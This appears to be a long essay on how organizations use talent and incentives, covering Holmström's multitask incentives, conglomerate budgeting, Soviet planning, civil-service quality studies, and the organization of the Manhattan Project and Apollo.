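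Now suppose the two tasks compete for the same hours and the firm needs both. If one pays better, the salesperson will spend all their time on it, so the commissions have to be equal. The best common rate is 20 percent, because a higher one would expose the salesperson to too much risk from the noisy measure. If the firm had no measure of reputation, the best commission on sales would be zero, and the firm would have to rely on the work people are willing to do for a fixed wage.

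Wells Fargo gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell extra products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the goals tightened, some opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million and thousands of employees lost their jobs. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. Even teachers who don't cheat can respond to such pressure by neglecting whatever the test leaves out.

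Holmström concludes that firms should often use weak bonuses and control behaviour in other ways, such as requiring fixed hours or forbidding outside work. He thinks attempts to bring market incentives inside the firm are generally misguided. That counts against Hanson's suggestion that a merged firm could keep each division's old accounts and performance pay. If divisions merge to cooperate, their managers need a reason to spend time helping one another, and help is harder to measure than a division's profit.

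### How conglomerates divide their money

Conglomerates own businesses in unrelated industries, so their divisions have little to coordinate but still compete for the same money. US oil companies became conglomerates when oil prices were high. Exxon went into electric motors, and Mobil bought the retailer Montgomery Ward. The results were often poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Firms Need to Recall How Quick Fixes Fail* reported in 1985 that Atlantic Richfield had written off nearly $800 million in unrelated assets.

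*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) used the 1986 collapse in oil prices as a natural experiment on the non-oil divisions of oil companies. Cheaper oil should not make an unrelated business a worse investment, so if these divisions cut investment more than their competitors did, the cause was probably in the parent company. They did cut investment significantly relative to their industry medians, and the cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

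Lamont thought the parent companies had run short of cash. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, tested this on the same 26 companies. If a new shortage had forced them to cut investment, their cash flow would have fallen by more than their investment did, but this happened at only 12 companies. At six others, cash flow rose. Together the 26 held $31.5 billion in cash and liquid securities in 1986, over a quarter more than the year before, and 14 bought back shares. Schnure thought many had cut spending because they saw fewer profitable projects.

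His figures make a cash shortage unlikely at most of the companies, but they don't explain why non-oil divisions cut back more than other firms in their industries. A company with plenty of money might still have cut every division's budget in a bad year, because sparing some would have started a quarrel. It might also have used the crisis to stop subsidizing divisions that had been wasting money, in which case the cuts were an improvement.

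Broader studies have found that conglomerates are slow to move money to where it would earn most. Shin and Stulz found that investment in a company's smallest division depended on the cash flow of the other divisions, and found no evidence that divisions in industries with better opportunities got more. They proposed that each division's share of the budget is slow to change. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein examined 165 conglomerates in 1979, using Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, as a sign of good opportunities. Divisions in high-q manufacturing industries invested less than independent firms in the same industries, and divisions in low-q ones invested more. This pattern was stronger where top managers owned little of the company's stock, which suggests that those managers were acting partly in their own interest.

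Company accounts don't show how much each manager asked for. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2013) uses planned and actual budgets from inside one multinational conglomerate, along with a survey of the heads of its business units. An earlier version describes five years of data on 22 units in 5 divisions. All the unit managers asked for more than they needed. When the company had unexpected cash, more powerful and better connected managers got more of it. In the 2010 working paper, they raised investment about 40 percent more than less powerful managers did. Greater ability does not seem to be the reason, since their units performed worse afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that managers' influence misdirects money, though it comes from a single company.

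If such politics were very expensive, investors should pay less for a conglomerate than for its parts. In *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, Berger and Ofek (1995) used typical valuations in each division's industry to estimate what it would be worth as an independent firm. The average conglomerate was worth 13 to 15 percent less than the sum of these estimates, a gap known as the diversification discount.

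But the discount may exist because weak firms diversify. A firm worth 15 percent less than its competitors both before and after it diversifies adds to the discount, even though diversifying did not lower its value. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, allowed for the characteristics that lead firms to diversify, and the discount shrank or became a premium. Villalonga (2004), in *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?*, compared diversifying firms with similar firms that had not diversified and found no discount. In another paper that year, she used Census data on individual business locations instead of the divisions that companies report, and found that conglomerates traded at a premium. So lobbying may waste a lot of money in some conglomerates without making conglomerates worth less, on average, than separate firms would be.

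### An economy run as one organization

The Soviet Union tried to run most of an economy as a single organization, far larger than any company has been. From the late 1920s its planners set output targets and allocated materials, ministries divided these among enterprises, and managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets. The comparison with a firm is inexact because households could choose among the goods in the shops and, for much of the period, workers could change jobs.

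Planners didn't know how much a factory could produce, so they based each year's target largely on the previous year's output. A manager who did well therefore got a harder target, which economists call the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled what this does to a bonus. Suppose a manager earns b for each unit above target, and the target moves a fraction λ of the way towards actual output every year. An extra unit earns b now but raises the following targets by λ, then λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the manager discounts future income at a rate r per year, the bonus is worth only

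b × r/(r + λ)

With r at 10 percent and λ at one half, the manager effectively keeps a sixth of the bonus. The manager therefore has reason to hide spare capacity and beat the target only slightly, unless they expect to change jobs before the harder targets arrive.

Targets, like a salesperson's commission, could also reward the wrong behavior. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tons. Planners could add targets for quality or cost, but a manager with many targets still had to decide which ones to miss.

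Friedrich Hayek's objection to planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) would apply even if Soviet managers had loyally reported their true capacity and made lighter chandeliers. Much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier can deliver early. It changes constantly, and people often can't put it into the statistics that a planning office uses. Hayek argued that the people on the spot should therefore make the decisions, using prices to take account of how their choices affect everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize on it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

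Supporters of socialism had already proposed ways to plan without private markets in factories and materials. Milgrom and Roberts quote the economist Fred Taylor, who argued in 1929 that a socialist state could give citizens an income, let them spend it as they liked, and produce what they bought. In the 1930s Oskar Lange suggested that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where there were surpluses. He later thought that computers had made these adjustments unnecessary. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second.

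Holmström's first job was a small test of this idea. Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, hired him to run a planning model with thousands of variables, which was meant to help top management decide where to invest. The company had computers but lacked the data. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the most money. Holmström came to believe that good data would have been very hard to get even from well-intentioned people, because the quality of the data varied and connected factories disagreed about the numbers. His own attempt to design better incentives for investment planning failed, but he had some success with small models that helped individual factories plan for themselves. When one of these gave a strange answer, he could ask the factory what the model had left out.

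At Ahlstrom the failures of motive and information occurred together, but they need different remedies. The ratchet effect would disappear if managers were loyal, or if planners could see each factory's capacity for themselves. Loyalty would not solve Hayek's problem, because an honest manager may be unable to describe what he knows or may not realize that it matters elsewhere. Better records and faster computers can help with Hayek's problem, but they wouldn't stop a minister from favouring his own region. We also can't tell from Hayek's argument how large an organization can become before it needs prices, and firms much larger than Ahlstrom plan a great deal internally. But those firms can use market prices for most of what they buy and sell, while Soviet planners had to do without them.

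*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education. The Soviet Union could raise investment by order, but each addition yielded less than the last. Japan and South Korea also grew by accumulating capital quickly, but their returns fell less. Easterly and Fischer attributed the difference mainly to a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that Soviet industry had difficulty replacing workers with machines.

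If the elasticity of substitution is 0.4 and capital and labour have equal weights, doubling the capital raises output by 30 percent, and doubling it again adds only 13 percent. With the same workforce, no amount of capital could raise output more than 59 percent above its starting level. The growth figures cannot show why substitution was so hard in the Soviet Union. Managers may have had little to gain from reorganizing their factories around new machines, or planners may not have known where the machines would be useful. Easterly and Fischer also found tentative evidence that military spending held growth back.

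## Civil services: how far the quality of officials changes what states achieve

Even governments that leave most production to markets need officials to collect taxes, buy supplies and build roads. These officials rarely have competitors, and most of what they provide has no price, so profits can't show which governments are well run. Political scientists instead study state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. If able staff make an organization powerful, states with better officials should achieve more with the same money.

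### Weber's model

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described an ideal type of bureaucracy in which officials work in a hierarchy with clear responsibilities and apply written rules impartially. They win their posts through education and examinations instead of family connections, and can expect a long career with promotions. *Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch, 1999) explains how this could reduce agency costs. An official who expects decades of promotions has more to lose by taking a bribe. Colleagues who were all hired on merit are also more likely to share the organization's goals than people who owe their jobs to different patrons.

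Weber's model describes how a state organizes its officials, while state capacity is what they manage to do. Researchers have measured capacity by tax revenue, by the share of public projects that get finished, by the prices a government pays, and by the ratings of corruption and red tape that consultancies sell to investors. All of these measures also reflect things other than capacity. A government may collect little tax because its voters want low taxes. Evans and Rauch point out that consultants know which economies are growing, and may rate those countries' officials higher for that reason.

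### Bureaucracy and economic growth

Evans and Rauch therefore asked about structure instead of quality. Between 1993 and 1996 they collected answers from 126 experts on the bureaucracies of 35 developing countries. The ten questions included how many senior officials in the main economic agencies had entered by examination, how long they stayed, and how their pay compared with that of private managers. The scores ranged from 1 for Kenya to 13.5 for Singapore.

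The scores had a correlation of 0.67 with economic growth between 1970 and 1990. Allowing for each country's starting point, Evans and Rauch estimated

G = −44.5 − 0.02·Y + 15.8·E + 16.05·W

where G is the percentage growth in income per head over the twenty years, Y is income per head in 1965, E is the average years of schooling in 1965, and W is the bureaucracy score. If two countries began with the same income and schooling, the one that scored a point higher would be expected to grow by an extra 16 percentage points over the two decades.

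Much of this effect comes from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. When Evans and Rauch allowed for whatever else those four had in common, the effect fell by 60 percent, to about 6 points of growth for each point of score. It was no longer robust when they also allowed for Africa and Latin America, though they considered that an extremely stringent test with only 35 countries. Pakistan had the same score as Hong Kong but grew far more slowly. The experts also knew by the 1990s which countries had succeeded. Factual questions limit the influence of this hindsight but can't remove it, because some answers, such as those about an official's prospects of promotion, still require judgement.

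Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in an article also called *Bureaucracy and Growth*, used data on countries across the world, some of it going back to 1789. This let them compare each country with itself over time, so that lasting features such as geography could not create a false link between bureaucracy and growth. Their estimates were mostly positive but modest, and usually not statistically significant. They concluded that earlier comparisons between countries had vastly overstated the relationship.

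Their method may instead understate the effect. Bureaucracies change slowly, so most differences between them are lasting, and the method discards lasting differences. It is also hard to know how impartially a country's officials behaved in 1820, and random errors in the scores push the estimated effect towards zero. Cornell and colleagues found signs of a stronger effect in recent decades, which could mean either that modern economies depend more on their officials or that the recent scores are more accurate. A merit-based service may well help an economy grow, but nobody has shown by how much.

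### Who does the buying

Growth also depends on wars, harvests and export prices, so what officials contribute is easier to see in a task with a measurable result. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examines 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. A hospital or school that needs supplies works with a procurement officer, who writes the specification, sets a maximum price and runs an online auction. Because the goods are standard, the officer's job is to follow the rules and pay as little as possible.

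Many officers bought for several organizations, and many organizations used several officers, so Best and colleagues could separate their effects. Suppose a hospital starts paying less for the same gloves when a new officer arrives, and that officer's other clients also pay less than usual. The saving then probably comes from the officer. In simplified form, the logarithm of the price is

log p = a + h + x + e

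where a is the effect of the officer, h that of the organization, x covers the type of good and other circumstances, and e is the remainder. Officers and organizations together explained 39 percent of the variance in quality-adjusted prices, with roughly equal shares. If all of them had been equally effective, the standard deviation of prices would have been about 22 percent smaller, since √0.61 is 0.78.

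Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year. The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Both matter because in 22 percent of cases the officer approved only one supplier, who then got the contract at the maximum price. The buyers who got low prices also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns.

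Officers earned flat salaries in all the cases that Best and colleagues knew of, so bonuses don't explain the differences. But an effect that persists when an officer changes employers could come from skill, effort, honesty or useful contacts, and an examination might not detect any of these. The results also cover only standard goods, where price captures most of what the state wants. They are weak evidence of how much a good official adds when designing a school system or negotiating a treaty.

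The same data show that a rule's effects can depend on who applies it. For part of each year, suppliers who won an auction with certain foreign goods received only 85 percent of their bid, to favour domestic manufacturers. This rule cut prices by 12 percent under the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7 percent under the most effective quarter, although it might have been expected to raise prices by driving away competitors. Few firms had been bidding in the badly run auctions, and more local firms took part because the rule improved their chances of winning. The well-run auctions already had plenty of bidders.

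### What higher pay buys

A state might get better officials by offering higher salaries, but higher salaries might also attract people who care about the money and not about public service. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this in 2011, when the Mexican government wanted to hire about 350 people for a development programme. They randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos, and tested every applicant. The study covered 1,920 people in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

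The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and more suitable personalities, who were no less inclined towards public service. People offered the job were also more likely to accept it. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of labour supply of about 2, meaning that the number of people willing to take the job rises roughly as the square of the wage, so a 10 percent raise would let the government hire about 21 percent more people.

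This also means that the state bids up its own costs when it expands. If everyone in the same job gets the same wage w, hiring one more person means paying that person and slightly raising everybody else's pay. With an elasticity of ε, the extra cost is

w(1 + 1/ε)

which is 1.5w when ε is 2. A ministry that doubles its staff without lowering its standards would have to raise wages by about 41 percent, so its wage bill would grow to 2.8 times its old size.

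The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not how much they achieved in the job. It also did not make anyone more able, and the government may have drawn its recruits away from schools and businesses that also needed them, so the gain to Mexico could be smaller than the gain to the programme.

These results could mean that rich countries have better officials because they can afford them, and that good administration is more a result of growth than a cause. Among Evans and Rauch's 35 countries, though, the bureaucracy score had almost no correlation with income in 1965 (0.05). One reason may be that a government competes for staff with other employers in its own country, so where private managers earn little, it can attract the best graduates without paying much. But all 35 countries were developing ones, and Evans and Rauch acknowledge that rich countries generally have more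 developed bureaucracies, so wealth could still explain a large part of the gap between Kenya and Denmark.

### Friends in high places

Merit recruitment also changes how officials behave in office. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) examines this using records of British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of the Colonial Office, could appoint governors at his discretion. After that, an independent board limited his choice.

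The data in Xu's 2017 version cover 456 governors in 70 colonies. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, both belonged to the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Governors served six-year terms, while ministers lasted about three years on average. A governor could therefore become connected while serving in the same colony, when an old schoolmate became minister in London, and lose the connection when that minister left.

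Before 1930, governors earned about 10 percent more when they were connected to the minister, because he sent them to better-paid colonies, which tended to be larger and closer to London. In the same post, they raised 4 percent less revenue a year when connected. In *The costs of public sector patronage*, his summary for the website Microeconomic Insights, Xu traces most of the loss to tax exemptions for the settler elite. Investment in public works also fell. After the reform, connected governors no longer got better posts or raised less revenue.

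A change of minister does not alter a governor's intelligence, so the 4 percent measures the effect of having a friend in power. Patronage may also put the wrong people in office, which would add to the harm. The Colonial Office wanted revenue, but raising more of it did not necessarily make the inhabitants better off. Depression, war and the approach of independence also changed a governor's work after 1930, but they could explain Xu's result only if they affected connected and unconnected governors differently.

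Xu's estimate of the long-run effects is harder to believe. In the 2017 version, Xu estimated that each additional year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered a country's tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 percent of GDP. Ten such years would lower it by 7 percent of GDP, a large part of what many poor countries collect. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) again found lower fiscal capacity in countries that had more patronage governors. The direction of the effect may be right, but there are few former colonies to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

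Patronage also reduced performance in more routine work. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) studied American post offices after the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to protect some federal employees from political dismissal. As the protection spread to smaller cities, delivery errors fell and productivity rose. The improvement was greatest in election years, when offices without protection lost many experienced workers.

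### Autonomy and monitoring

A state that has recruited good officials must still decide how closely to supervise them. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined a survey of management in the Nigerian civil service with engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 public projects, such as wells and clinics. Nigeria had much to gain from better management, as 38 percent of the projects never started.

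Organizations that gave officials more autonomy, meaning more say in how to carry out their work, completed a larger share of their projects. A one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy went with an 18 percent higher completion rate, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring went with a 14 percent lower rate. Rasul and Rogger suggest that officials had several duties and the incentives covered them badly. Evaluations also depended partly on superiors' subjective opinions, which gave officials a reason to please their superiors instead of finishing projects. This is the same problem as with Holmström's salesperson, with the added difficulty that the person judging the work may not know how well it is going.

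Survey data can't show which way the effect runs. A minister might impose more checks on a department because its projects keep failing, and leave a successful one alone. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same pattern in 3,600 Ghanaian projects, but those results are also correlations and can't show the direction either.

A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, avoids this problem. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly gave some procurement officers more authority to buy without approval from government auditors, and offered some of them bonuses for good value. The extra authority reduced prices by about 9 percent with no loss of quality. It helped most where the auditor had been holding up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses alone had little effect except where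 the auditor did not cause such delays, since an officer who must wait months for approval can do little to earn a bonus.

The Punjab experiment supports the Nigerian finding about autonomy, at least where the monitors are part of the problem. It doesn't show that officials in general need less supervision. In a government with honest auditors and corrupt buyers, more autonomy would probably make things worse.

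### A thousand officers in India

Xu's sample of governors excludes India, which a separate ministry administered. The Indian Civil Service (ICS) was probably the most famous attempt to govern a large population with a small, carefully selected staff. It chose recruits by competitive examination from 1855, three years before the Crown took over from the East India Company. In the early twentieth century, the ICS had about a thousand officers. About 230 million of India's nearly 300 million people lived in provinces under direct British rule, so there was about one officer for every 230,000 people in those provinces.

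The basic unit was the district, which averaged nearly a million people. Its head, usually an ICS officer, was responsible for land revenue and public order and also acted as a magistrate. He could do all this because others did nearly all of the work. Indian officials ran the subdivisions of his district, and village accountants recorded who farmed each field and how much they owed. In Bengal and some other regions, landlords collected rent from the farmers and paid a share to the state. Indian princes governed more than a fifth of the population under British supervision.

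A full count of the minds that ran British India would therefore reach hundreds of thousands, and the ICS was only the top layer. Williamson's model would predict heavy losses as orders passed down through so many people. The British limited the damage by asking for little beyond revenue and order, and by leaving much of village life to people who already had authority there. They also gave up much information. A district officer who changed posts every few years, and often spoke the local language poorly, could not easily tell whether an accountant had falsified the records.

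Force supported British rule in India. Britain kept roughly 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers there in the early twentieth century. The police and courts punished resistance, and in 1942 the government used more than fifty army battalions to put down the Quit India movement. A thousand officers could not have ruled without this force and the cooperation of the Indians who served as soldiers, policemen and clerks.

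The small staff also limited what the state could do. Schools need a teacher in every classroom, and talented district officials cannot replace those teachers. In 1941, after more than eighty years of Crown rule, only about one Indian in six could read and write. The government had never made mass education a priority, so the figure reflects its aims and budget as well as its shortage of staff.

Able officials can also carry out terrible policies. When crops failed in Bihar in 1874, the British administrator Richard Temple imported large amounts of rice from Burma. Few people starved, but critics attacked him for extravagance. In 1877 the government sent him to a larger famine in southern India with instructions to economize, and he cut the daily ration on relief works to about a pound of grain and a small sum of money. Several million people died in the famine of 1876–78. The same experienced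 administrator carried out both policies, though his orders don't account for the whole difference in deaths, because the second famine was also longer and more widespread.

Whom the service recruited also mattered. In a separate paper on the influenza pandemic of 1918, Xu found that fewer people died in towns under an Indian district officer than under a British one, apparently because the Indian officers provided better relief. Both groups belonged to the same service and had the same powers. Britain held the entrance examination only in London until 1922, which kept out most of the Indians who might have passed it.

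### More minds, better minds or better rules

None of these studies measured what happens when a government simply hires more officials, so they can't rule out large gains from extra staff. Evans and Rauch offer a hint that size is not what distinguishes an effective state. In their sample, countries with higher bureaucracy scores tended to have lower government consumption as a share of the economy (a correlation of −0.35). They also suggest that it may be enough to have a merit-based service in the main economic agencies, without reforming the entire bureaucracy. That could be true of economic policy, where a good decision by a small group affects everyone. More people are essential where the total output depends on how many people do the work, as in teaching and nursing.

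The strongest evidence for hiring abler officials comes from Russian procurement, where the individual officer accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prices. Better rules have firmer causal evidence. Xu's governors and the buyers in Punjab did better work under different rules without any change in their ability. The effect of a rule also depends on the ability of officials, since one rule in Russia saved 12 percent under the worst buyers but almost nothing under the best. A government with weak officials may therefore gain more from redesigning its procedures than one with excellent officials, and it can usually change its procedures sooner than it can replace its staff.

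The measured gains are modest but worth having: 4 percent more revenue from a governor without a friend in London, 9 percent lower prices in Punjab, and perhaps 12 percent lower spending in Russia. A state that achieved all three would be richer than its neighbours, but not by enough to dominate them. These studies concern routine work, however, in which even the best official can only bring a price down to what the goods cost to supply. An able group might make far more difference to a task that nobody has yet managed to do.

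## The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme

The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945 and put the first people on the Moon in 1969. It achieved each goal within a decade of committing to it, by giving one large programme a single goal and ample funds. People who hope to cure a disease or replace oil still call for a new Manhattan Project or a new Apollo, assuming that enough talent and money in one place can solve almost any problem.

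### How large they were and how much was research

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives workforce figures based on the project's personnel records, and *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) also gives workforce figures.

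| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 (June 1944) | about 411,000 (1965, all of NASA) |

The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, but the monthly accounts in Hewlett and Anderson's official history put it in 1944, at $939 million. NASA's workforce included people working on other missions, since Apollo took about two thirds of the agency's budget in 1966.

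Most of these people did no research. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand employees, under 2 percent of the project's peak workforce. Scientists also worked on the bomb in Chicago, Berkeley and New York, but builders and plant operators far outnumbered them. According to Kevin O'Neil's chapter in *Atomic Audit* (1998), more than four fifths of the money spent by the end of 1945 went to the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos.

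The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing to its peak in 22 months, even though about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month. Wellerstein estimates that making the first bombs took about half a million people in all. A carpenter could replace another carpenter without learning any physics, so this hiring did not cause the chaos one would expect from Brooks's law. Many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

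In 1965 NASA employed 34,300 people, and its contractors employed another 376,700 on NASA work. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the total, or about 7,000 people. This small share suggests that the programme needed far more engineering than new science. It understates how much thinking Apollo required, though, because engineers at the contractors designed most of the rockets and spacecraft.

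### Several routes to one bomb

The idea that started the American project came from a very small group. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Britain's MAUD Committee built on their work, and in July 1941 it estimated that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, reports that two American committees of eminent scientists studied uranium that same summer and found no weapon that was likely to matter soon. The British had the better plan but lacked the resources to carry it out during the war.

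The difficulty was getting the material. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. Physicists could exploit its slightly lower weight by bending a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet, pushing uranium gas through a porous barrier, or spinning the gas in a centrifuge. A single 1940 instrument using the magnetic method would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram. Another option was to avoid separation by breeding plutonium, a new element that also splits, in a reactor, or "pile".

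In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not tell which of these four routes was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. That November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and sent the other three directly to full-scale construction. The committee had considered pursuing only the magnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, but James Conant, the president of Harvard, persuaded it not to.

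Suppose that a bomb needs both a fuel and a way to set it off, and that any one approach to either has an even chance of working in time. With one approach to each, the chance of getting a bomb is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. With three independent approaches to each, it rises to (1 − 0.5³)², or 77 percent, because only one of the three has to work. Adding approaches doesn't protect against an error that they all share. If the British had been wrong about how fast neutrons split uranium-235, every method of separating it might have produced metal that was useless for a bomb.

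The laboratories competed for approval, which gave them a reason to oversell their methods. Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge, therefore sent an outside committee of one engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three people from the chemical company DuPont to inspect them. Lawrence gave an impassioned presentation, but the committee recommended only a small magnetic plant. Conant disagreed, and they settled on a compromise.

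None of the separation methods was good enough alone. A fourth method, thermal diffusion, used the temperature difference between a hot pipe and a cold one. The government's Uranium Committee had decided in 1940 that the method was not worth pursuing, but the Navy continued to fund it for its own purposes. Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built in 1944. By the next year, that plant was enriching uranium slightly, the gas plant was enriching it further, and Lawrence's magnets were completing the enrichment. The project benefited because the Navy, a separate organization, had judged the same idea differently.

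Working quickly also caused problems. Engineers settled the factory designs before the research was complete, and Gosling describes the repeated shutdowns and troubleshooting that came from skipping pilot plants. Groves told DuPont to start designing the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first sustained chain reaction. Secrecy saved time because Groves could make decisions without political argument, but it also kept useful knowledge from people. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, he found staff handling large amounts of enriched uranium in solution who did not know that water makes a chain reaction easier to start.

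### The switch to implosion

Los Alamos had planned to detonate both uranium and plutonium with a gun that fired one piece of metal into another. In the spring and summer of 1944, Segrè's measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor emitted too many stray neutrons. These neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. By then Hanford was nearly ready to produce plutonium, so the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on it might have been wasted.

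Seth Neddermeyer and a small group had been working since 1943 on an alternative called implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough to explode. The pressure has to be almost perfectly even, and at first many of his colleagues doubted that this was possible. In July 1944 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned the plutonium gun. The next month he reorganized Los Alamos around implosion, with one new division for the explosives and another for the physics of the device. The device worked in its first test, on 16 July 1945.

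Oppenheimer's turn to implosion was probably the best demonstration of what concentrating experts could achieve. He already had specialists in explosives, metals, theory and measurement in one place, and they were free to discuss the whole problem. He could move them to a new task within weeks, without bargaining with their employers. Tens of thousands of additional workers at Oak Ridge would not have helped. The uranium gun design also remained available, so he could pursue implosion without risking the entire project.

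### Making the parts of Apollo fit

Apollo's main problem was reliability. Jerome Lederer, NASA's safety director for human spaceflight, pointed out that Apollo 8 had 5.6 million parts, so even if 99.9 percent of them worked, 5,600 would be defective. Thousands of companies made the parts, and a change made by one company could ruin the work of another.

NASA controlled this with systems management, which the Air Force had developed for its ballistic missiles. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, brought it to Apollo in 1964. Engineers wrote down how each piece had to connect to the pieces around it. Anyone who wanted to change an approved design had to show a control board how the change would affect other parts, the cost and the schedule. A company could therefore freely redesign the inside of its own component, but needed permission for changes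 that affected other components. Stephen Johnson argues in *The Secret of Apollo* (2002) that these procedures let ordinary organizations build complex machines without depending on a few exceptional people.

The procedures also produced vast amounts of paperwork, and they could not catch a danger that nobody had recognized. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. Their cabin was filled with pure oxygen and contained flammable materials. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and tightened its controls.

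Apollo could also save time in testing. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers normally flew a new rocket's first stage with dummy upper stages, and added working ones on later flights. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, insisted on all-up testing, in which every stage would be live on the first flight. If the lower stage failed, engineers would learn nothing about the others, but if it worked they would save several rockets and many months. Mueller could take this risk because the contractors had already fired the stages on the ground.

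The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. On the second flight, two engines in the second stage shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers found the causes, and the third Saturn V took three men around the Moon in December 1968. Von Braun later wrote that without all-up testing the landing could not have happened as early as 1969.

### Rivals who also had talent

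Gosling concludes that Germany, which should have been the Manhattan Project's most dangerous rival, was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its start. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg was one of the world's leading physicists. But early in 1942, as the United States was committing itself to building a bomb, the German army decided that one would come too late to affect the war. Fewer than a hundred scientists worked on uranium, and separate groups competed for the small supplies of uranium metal and heavy water.

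Germany had no factories on the scale of Oak Ridge or Hanford, and no theorist could have produced a bomb without them. That is enough to explain why Germany did not build one, although historians still argue over whether Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb would work or did not want to build it. Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists, some of whom went on to work for the Allies.

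The Soviet Union did build the factories, and its first bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the project, a similar share of the population to the half million in the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied the design. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved them one or two years. They still had to find uranium ore, build reactors and check the stolen information, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

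The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first human into space but lost the race to the Moon. It did not formally adopt the goal of a landing until August 1964, three years after President Kennedy had done so for the United States, and it assigned a flight around the Moon to one design bureau and the landing to another. Sergei Korolev, who led the landing effort, also quarrelled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, and turned to a designer of aircraft engines instead. His engines were smaller, so the first stage of the N1 Moon rocket needed thirty of them, compared with five engines in the first stage of the Saturn V.

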